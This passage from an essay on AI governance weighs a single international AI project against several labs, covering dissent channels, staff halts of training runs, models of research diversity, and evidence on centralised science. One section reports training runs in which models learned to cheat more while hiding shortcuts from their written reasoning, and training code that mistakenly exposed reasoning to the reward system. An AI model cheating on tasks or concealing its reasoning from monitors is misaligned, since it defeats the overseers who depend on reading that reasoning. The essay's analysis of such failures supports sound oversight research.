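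The project could avoid that by accepting the jurisdiction of the International Labour Organization's tribunal, as CERN has done, so that its own governors would not appoint the judges. The charter should also let the judges hear witnesses, suspend a dismissal while they consider it, and order reinstatement without letting the project pay compensation instead. The judges would need technical advisers with security clearance, because they might not be able to understand an employee's safety concern without seeing classified test results.

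Neither of these gets the information to anyone who can act on it, so staff also need a protected right to go to the parliaments of member countries. American intelligence officers have a similar right. They can take an urgent concern to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees in Congress.

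In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence, on advice from the Justice Department, did not pass on to Congress a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. Congress learned of its existence from the inspector general. A charter should therefore let staff contact a parliamentary committee directly, and Gofman and Tamplin's experience suggests that staff should not be limited to the committee responsible for the project. If nine countries joined, more than nine committees might have access to dangerous secrets, so governments would have to accept some risk of leaks. They could reduce that risk by having committees read the material in a secure room.

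Most disagreements should not have to go that far. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel for a US government project, based mainly on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power. She recommends requiring leaders to resolve a dissenting opinion rather than only informing them of it. At the NRC, a three-person panel reviews the disagreement. Ideally, its members understand the technical issue and work outside the dissenter's chain of command. The dissenter can appeal the decision.

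Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that an AI project could draw its panel from the internal audit team. Contractors should also be able to use the dissent channel, which matters for any international project that hires companies to build its models. A surrogate could represent dissenters to keep them anonymous, since some agencies have retaliated against people who used such channels despite formally prohibiting retaliation. But anonymity may not last long in a small alignment team if only two people could have noticed the problem.

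The channel also needs legal backing. The US Office of Special Counsel considers it untested whether whistleblower law protects people who use dissent channels. Federal contractors are protected if they report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and California uses nearly the same wording. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that such a danger may be hard to prove with AI, since experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and when it might happen. She cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. An international charter could adopt that test from the start, and Congress could adopt it for the private labs.

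Hastings-Woodhouse would also let any member of the technical staff, however junior, halt a training run. A designated colleague would carry out the halt, and increasingly senior people would have to approve it the longer it lasted, with the board making the final decision. Toyota's factory workers have long been able to stop the production line in a similar way. Somebody could abuse this power to sabotage the project, so she offers a weaker version in which staff can only request a halt and the audit or risk team must respond quickly.

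A dissent channel or a halt may fix the problem without anyone outside hearing about it. The NRC addresses this by releasing a redacted file of a closed case if the dissenter asks. An AI project could do the same, with the outside tribunal deciding what to redact. It could also send every file, unredacted, to the parliamentary committees.

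## Whether one institution narrows alignment research

A dissent channel may let a researcher stop a bad training run, but it doesn't give her the money or computing power to try another method. In a single international project, the managers who chose the method she doubts would probably also decide whether to fund her alternative. With several labs, she could take the idea elsewhere if another lab was willing to support it. Economists and philosophers have long studied how a field should divide its effort between the most promising approaches and those less likely to succeed, and whether anyone needs to plan the division.

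### Splitting a budget

In 1961 the economist Richard Nelson asked when it makes sense to develop several solutions to one problem at the same time, with military equipment such as aircraft in mind. Early estimates of what a new design will cost and how well it will work are often badly wrong, but the first stages of development are cheap and the sponsor learns a lot from them. So it can make sense to start several designs and drop the weaker ones before spending much on them. More designs are worth starting when the sponsor knows less at the start.

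Nobody knows which alignment method will work, so Nelson's argument seems to support trying many. But the argument also depends on the cheap first stage being informative. Results on small models may not hold for large ones, so an early trial could eliminate a method that would have worked on a large model.

Suppose a project can either fund one alignment method fully or split its budget equally among three. With full funding, the methods would have a 30%, 20% and 10% chance of working, independently of each other. If each method would have the same chance with a third of the budget, a project that splits its budget fails only when all three methods fail, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 50%. Splitting the budget therefore gives the project about a 50% chance of success, compared with 30% for funding only the most promising method.

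If the chances fall in proportion to the funds, they become 10%, 6.7% and 3.3%. The chance that at least one method works is then 19%, and the project would do better to fund only the favourite. Splitting the money is as good as funding only the favourite when each method keeps about 55% of its chance on a third of the money. Work that mostly needs a few good people probably keeps more than that. A method that requires training a frontier-sized model may keep much less, since a third of a training run is of little use.

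The methods may also share an assumption, for example that a model's written reasoning reveals its intentions. Suppose this assumption has a 50% chance of being true, and the methods have 60%, 40% and 20% chances of working if it is true and no chance if it is false. Each method has the same overall chance as before, but the chance that at least one works falls to 40%, even with no loss from splitting the money.

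| How the money is spent | Chance that at least one method works |
|---|---|
| Everything on the favourite | 30% |
| A third each, with every chance intact | 50% |
| A third each, with chances falling in proportion | 19% |
| A third each, with chances intact but one shared assumption | 40% |
| Three separate labs, all backing the favourite | 30% |

Three labs that choose the same method do no better than one, assuming that success depends on the method and not on who tries it. The board of a single project could choose the 50% portfolio, but its managers might not want it. If they back all three methods, at least two will fail about 90% of the time, and the managers will have to explain those failures to the member governments. If they back only the favourite and it fails, they can say they followed the best advice.

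Nelson's stages would make the better choice easier to defend. Suppose the project tests three methods. Each trial costs 10% of the budget and reliably shows whether the method would work, and the remaining 70% is enough to finish one. The project would still have a 50% chance of success, and its failures would be small and planned for by the managers.

### Competing for credit

Separate labs need a reason not to all choose the most promising method. In 1990, the philosopher Philip Kitcher described a reason that requires no planner. He imagined scientists with two methods for discovering the structure of an important molecule. If each scientist picks the method more likely to work, they all pick the same one. But if each wants credit for the discovery, the popular method becomes less attractive as more people join it, because each has a smaller chance of being the one who succeeds.

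For example, suppose that *n* people working on the better method have a 0.6*n*/(*n* + 2) chance of success, and that the same number working on the worse method have half that chance. If all ten scientists in the field choose the better method, it has a 50% chance of success, and each scientist has a 5% chance of getting the credit. A scientist who moved alone to the worse method would have a 10% chance of getting the credit. Others will follow until seven are working on the better method and three on the worse one, at which point nobody gains by moving. At least one method then succeeds 56% of the time, which is the best that any division of the ten can achieve. Selfish choices won't always lead to the best division, but they can produce variety that scientists who cared only about finding the truth would miss.

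Kitcher's mechanism depends on who awards the credit. In an open field, someone who proves an unfashionable idea right can win recognition from people who had no part in rejecting it. Inside a single project, management would control computing time and promotions. Outside recognition would help only if the project let its scientists publish.

Competition between companies doesn't necessarily reward the most useful research either. A lab can make money from a method that helps models follow instructions. It has less to gain from proof that a widely favoured method fails, although that might be the most valuable result in the field. A government could offer prizes for such results whether there is one project or many labs, and it would want judges who had not built their careers on the method being challenged.

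### When sharing leads everyone astray

Researchers who have divided up the work still have to decide how quickly to share results. The philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated this in papers from 2007 and 2010. In his models, scientists choose between two methods without knowing which is better, then update their beliefs based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. Communities in which everyone sees all the results settle on a method faster, but they are more likely to settle on the worse one.

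Suppose the standard method works half the time and a new one works 60% of the time, though nobody knows that yet. Five labs each try the new method ten times and drop it if it succeeds fewer than five times. Each lab has about a 17% chance of dropping it. If the labs keep their results to themselves, the chance that all five drop it is about 0.01%. If they pool all 50 results and drop the method if it succeeds fewer than 25 times, the chance that they all drop it is about 6%.

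Pooling cuts each lab's risk of a mistake from 17% to 6%, but it makes the field as a whole more than 400 times as likely to abandon the better method. Once everybody has abandoned it, nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

Zollman's 2010 paper discusses a real case, the search for the cause of stomach ulcers. In 1954 the American doctor E. D. Palmer reported finding no bacteria in stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients. Researchers largely lost interest in the idea that bacteria cause ulcers until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the early 1980s and turned out to be right. Palmer's staining method was poorly suited to showing the bacterium, but his study was large and well known, so most researchers had no reason to repeat it.

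Zollman found that stubborn researchers can protect a field, just as slow communication can, because they keep working on a method after a bad result. A community with both does badly because its members never converge. A single project that hires scientists who believe in its programme may have few stubborn critics, and would then need some separation between its teams.

In 2017 Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reran this kind of model with a wider range of assumptions. They found that sharing results does noticeable harm only when the problem is hard, meaning that there are few researchers, the experiments are small and the methods are nearly equally good. Otherwise a well-connected community is about as reliable as a less connected one and gets its answer sooner. In the example above, if each lab tried the method 100 times, the chance that pooled results would lead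 them to drop it would fall from 6% to a few in a million.

Alignment researchers often run very large experiments by this standard, because they can ask a model thousands of questions in an afternoon. But when they test whether a training method produces honest models, a thousand answers from one model may count as a single trial. Developers release few frontier models each year and change many things at once between them. So Zollman's warning probably applies to judgements about how to train a model, and less to questions such as whether a given test catches lies in a given model.

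A single project could, for example, keep two teams from seeing each other's results for a year, much as the ATLAS and CMS experiments at CERN work mostly independently. But several labs could follow each other's results so closely that they all give up on a good idea together.

### Evidence from biomedicine

The essay *Centralization and Scientific Progress* notes that real science is messier than these models. It then turns to *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019), which examined 51,292 claims from 3,363 articles about how drugs and other chemicals affect human genes. One claim was that benzo(a)pyrene, a chemical in tobacco smoke, reduces the activity of a particular gene.

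Danchev and colleagues compared the claims with the results of a separate programme in which robots had tested thousands of chemicals on human cells. A claim counted as replicated if the gene's activity in the robots' experiments changed in the direction the article had reported. The published claims were right 55.6% of the time, compared with about half the time for guessing. Claims supported by many articles replicated considerably more often than those from a single article.

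To study centralisation, they used 2,493 claims that had support from at least two articles and a consistent effect in the robots' experiments. For each claim, they measured how far a few authors dominated the articles about it, and how much the articles overlapped in their authors, methods and references. The odds of replication in the most centralised community were 0.36 times those in the least centralised. A claim with a 70% chance of replicating in the least centralised community would therefore have about a 46% chance in the most centralised, no better than a guess. Claims from teams with separate authors, or with different methods, were much more likely to replicate.

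Outsiders could also be misled by the number of supporting articles. Danchev and colleagues predicted that a claim studied many times by a centralised community was about as likely to replicate as a claim in a single paper. Articles that shared an author agreed with each other 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for articles that didn't. If all twenty teams in a single project confirmed that a training method was safe, outsiders would need to know how many of those teams had shared people and tests.

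This is useful evidence, but it doesn't establish that centralisation causes unreliable results. Independent laboratories may prefer to work on strong effects that are easy to reproduce, which would make the results of decentralised communities replicate more often even if decentralisation didn't improve reliability. The study also compares small communities around individual claims, and some of these might contain several institutions but still depend on one dominant scientist. Finally, it measures whether results are right, not whether a field explores enough ideas.

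Danchev and colleagues also acknowledge that people who have worked together before waste less time coordinating, are more likely to get funding, and produce more. A centralised alignment programme might therefore get more done, but with less trustworthy results.

Dominant scientists may also discourage newcomers. The economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied the life sciences after 452 eminent researchers died before the end of their careers. The researchers' former collaborators published less in the affected fields. People who had never worked with the deceased published about 8% more, and an unusually large share of this new work became highly cited. The newcomers seem to have been reluctant to challenge the leaders while they were alive. A project with all the frontier models would be far harder to challenge than a famous professor.

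### Big projects and unpopular methods

A central project can support work on an unpopular idea. When Los Alamos opened in 1943, most of its physicists expected to fire one piece of nuclear material into another, as in a gun. Seth Neddermeyer proposed crushing a ball of plutonium with explosives instead. Many colleagues doubted this would work, but Oppenheimer let him pursue it with a small group. In 1944 measurements showed that the gun method would fail with reactor-produced plutonium, and Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory to expand the work Neddermeyer's group had begun.

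The wartime project also benefited from work it did not control. It had set aside one way of enriching uranium, but Philip Abelson kept developing it for the Navy. Enrichment was going too slowly in 1944, so Oppenheimer suggested using Abelson's method. The project quickly built a plant that fed partly enriched uranium to its other machines. If the project could have shut down every competing effort, it might not have had this option.

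The Human Genome Project is a less favourable example for supporters of a single project. According to *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up*, an essay on how to organise AI safety research, biologists criticised it because they feared that a narrow goal set by the government would stifle creativity. In 1997 James Weber and Eugene Myers argued for breaking up the whole genome at once, reading the fragments and using computers to reassemble them. The project's leaders preferred to map larger pieces first.

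Craig Venter's company Celera hired Myers and tried the faster method. The public project moved up its deadlines, and both groups published draft genomes in February 2001. Celera had used the public project's data, so scientists disputed how well its method had worked alone. Versions of the method still became standard for later genomes. If the public project had held a legal monopoly on sequencing, it could have stopped Celera from trying the method. An international AI project with a monopoly on frontier training could likewise stop others from trying alignment methods that require training a frontier model.

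### How much the labs already have in common

Figures on the concentration of alignment research are scarce, and the most useful count by method is already old. In 2024 Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams sorted 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, published between January 2022 and July 2024, into nine approaches. They identified three neglected topics that they didn't expect company incentives to fix: the behaviour of many interacting AI systems, designing systems to be safe from the start, and building deliberately flawed models to study. If three competitors neglect the same topics, separate ownership gives the field much less variety than one would expect.

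But the gaps don't have to last. Anthropic has since done a lot of work on deliberately flawed models, including the one it trained on tasks that rewarded cheating. A company can change its research agenda without persuading its rivals, and if the results are interesting, they may follow.

Funding outside the labs is also concentrated. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical safety research across a broad list of 21 areas. Many of the projects might not exist without the money, but a researcher whose idea doesn't fit a large funder's list has few other places to apply. The UK's AI Security Institute began its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. Anthropic was one of the backers, so this public programme was not wholly separate from the labs.

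*Building Big Science* argues that the labs' fellowships, academic collaborations, access programmes and government connections can also encourage outsiders to work within existing frameworks instead of trying a riskier question or a different method. It says that the labs' hiring favours engineers who can extend current methods, and that pressure to keep up leaves less room for basic science. The essay gives no figures, but it describes an ordinary way for a field to narrow without anyone intending it.

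Researchers at different labs increasingly write papers together. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It introduces a way to measure which pressures during reinforcement learning make a trait more common in a model. This kind of work could help every lab find out why its models cheat. But if the method has a flaw, the people best placed to notice may already have adopted it. The paper attributes its research agenda only to the Apollo authors, so researchers who work together don't always share a view of the whole problem.

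The clearest case of a common agenda is reading a model's chain of thought for signs of bad intentions. In a joint paper in July 2025, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several outside groups urged developers to preserve their ability to do this. They warned that the method was fragile, because training could teach models to write reasoning that looked harmless. The lead authors were Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, two of the researchers OpenAI later dismissed.

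### One mistake in the training code

Google researchers have measured how this can happen in an existing training run that had put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Under such pressure, a model can learn to stop mentioning that it is cheating.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the training run, signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with cheating became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the rate at which the model mentioned shortcuts stayed about the same.

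For every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it mentioned 89. If the 26% rise in signs of cheating reflects a similar rise in shortcuts, it took 126 at the end and mentioned about 80. Someone who read only its reasoning would see a modest improvement, even though the number of unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46.

The run was small and had no part in any production model, so it did little direct harm. However, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic mistakenly exposed the written reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward system in about 8% of training episodes. The same error had affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, before anyone noticed. A separate, much smaller error also affected Opus 4.6.

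Redwood Research thinks that checking 100 random samples would probably have caught the large error, if the checker knew what to look for. That error affected 8% of episodes, so 100 random samples would almost certainly include at least one of them. The smaller error affected fewer than one sample in 10,000, so the same check would have missed it at least 99% of the time. Redwood also points out that Anthropic didn't rely much on written reasoning in its safety case, and thinks Anthropic takes more care with the methods it does rely on.

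If one organisation trained every frontier model, an error in its shared code could affect all of them. The problem could persist after the code was fixed, because developers sometimes use an older model's reasoning to start training a new one, and Redwood warns that the new model could partly inherit the older one's habit of hiding things. With several developers, some models would probably be unaffected, and people could compare them with the affected ones. Cheng gives an example in which comparing models showed that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when it was released because the test didn't exist yet.

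Yet other labs could easily make the same kind of mistake, since Anthropic alone made it at least twice. Having several labs improves the chance that somebody notices the error and tells the others, who can then search their own training code, but it doesn't prevent an error that comes naturally to anyone using a common method. Redwood's post suggests an easy test, in which developers alter the reasoning in a sample of training episodes, leave everything else the same, and see whether the reward changes.

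Publication made this possible, and a single project could publish too. Its account of such an error would still be useful to makers of smaller models and to researchers who use its models' chains of thought as evidence. But no other frontier lab would exist to repeat the mistake or confirm the result on a different system. The project could restore part of this check by having two groups write separate training code, though this would be expensive.

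### What one project could do better

The best argument for concentration is that some alignment experiments may be too big for one lab. Suppose five labs each set aside, for alignment research, 40% of the computing power needed for a frontier training run. None could train a full model for research on its own. Together they could train two, one with a suspected flaw and one without, and find out what the flaw does at full scale. This assumes that a single project would spend at least as large a share of its computing power on alignment as the five labs did.

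A single project could also give all its alignment researchers full access to the strongest model, its training data and its checkpoints, access that outsiders now lack. It could tell all its teams which ideas had failed, whereas competing companies may each waste months on the same failed idea. Some of that repetition is useful as replication, but only if the results eventually become public.

A single project may also benefit basic research, because a treaty organisation with no product to sell could support work that might take ten years to produce results. *Building Big Science* proposes a similar project, modelled on CERN, with scientists from many fields and a goal broad enough to allow disagreement. It argues that scientists should build the project from the bottom up, starting with small collaborations that later combine. If a government created it from the top down, after an accident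 or in a race with another country, officials would probably settle on a goal too early. Most designs for a single international project are top-down, since only governments can enforce a monopoly.

Forethought expects pooled computing power to speed up a merged western project, but thinks bureaucracy and a loss of innovation could slow it down. It also notes that teams within one project may still race each other. This could help pluralism if the teams competed to find flaws in the project's favoured method, but would do little for it if they competed for management's approval.

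Researchers could get some of these benefits without a merger. Governments could buy enough computing power for occasional frontier-scale alignment experiments and let several independent groups propose them. The groups would need training methods from the companies, which would be harder to get than the money. But a company that refused to help could not stop the groups from studying a question.

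### If nobody knows enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think all of this is beside the point. In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare an international project to a group of alchemists, who could not have turned lead into gold even by working together on the plan they all liked best. They believe that humanity should eventually build AI smarter than people, but that no institution now has the technical ability to do it safely. They add that a joint project would need a ban on everyone else building such AI anyway, to give it enough time, so they see no reason to let the project itself go ahead.

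If they are right about the science, dividing the budget well makes little difference. If the chances in the earlier example were 100 times smaller, the three methods would have a 0.3%, 0.2% and 0.1% chance of working. Pursuing all three would give about a 0.6% chance of success, which is twice the chance from pursuing only the best one but still very low. Someone who accepts their estimate should want neither the single project nor the inspected labs to build superintelligence.

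The comparison with alchemy assumes the point in dispute. Alchemists failed because no chemical reaction can turn one element into another. Nobody has shown a comparable barrier to aligning AI, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that one exists. They base their view on how little researchers now understand, but other researchers think methods tested on today's models will help with stronger ones. Independent research would be useful even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, because a group that proved the leading methods won't scale would give governments a good reason to stop.

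They also worry that the director of an international institute might see approving research as part of the job, and might have to refuse thousands of proposals over decades while scientists promised cures for cancer. If 1,000 of the proposals are dangerous and the director has a 99.9% chance of refusing each one, the chance of refusing all of them is about 37%. The same calculation applies to a regulator overseeing several labs, who might receive more applications.

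Yudkowsky and Soares expect repeated delays to wear people down. Operators at Chernobyl had attempted versions of their safety test in 1982, 1984 and 1985 before the disastrous attempt in 1986. NASA had postponed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger three times in quick succession before the flight that killed its crew. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that three delays may be the most people can tolerate. These examples support a warning about delays but not a fixed limit, since NASA had postponed the previous shuttle flight more than three times and it landed safely. They also say they are less sure about institutions than about AI.

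Hastings-Woodhouse has a partial answer. She wants a centralised project to measure from the beginning how hard alignment is. If cheating and deception persist as models grow, that would be evidence that the problem is hard, and the project should be ready to give up on building AGI quickly. Setting the measures in advance would help a director refuse to go ahead, because the scientists would have agreed to the test before seeing the results. After a third failure, the director could also ask people employed elsewhere whether the fault lay in the test or the model, since they would have less reason to be embarrassed by another delay.
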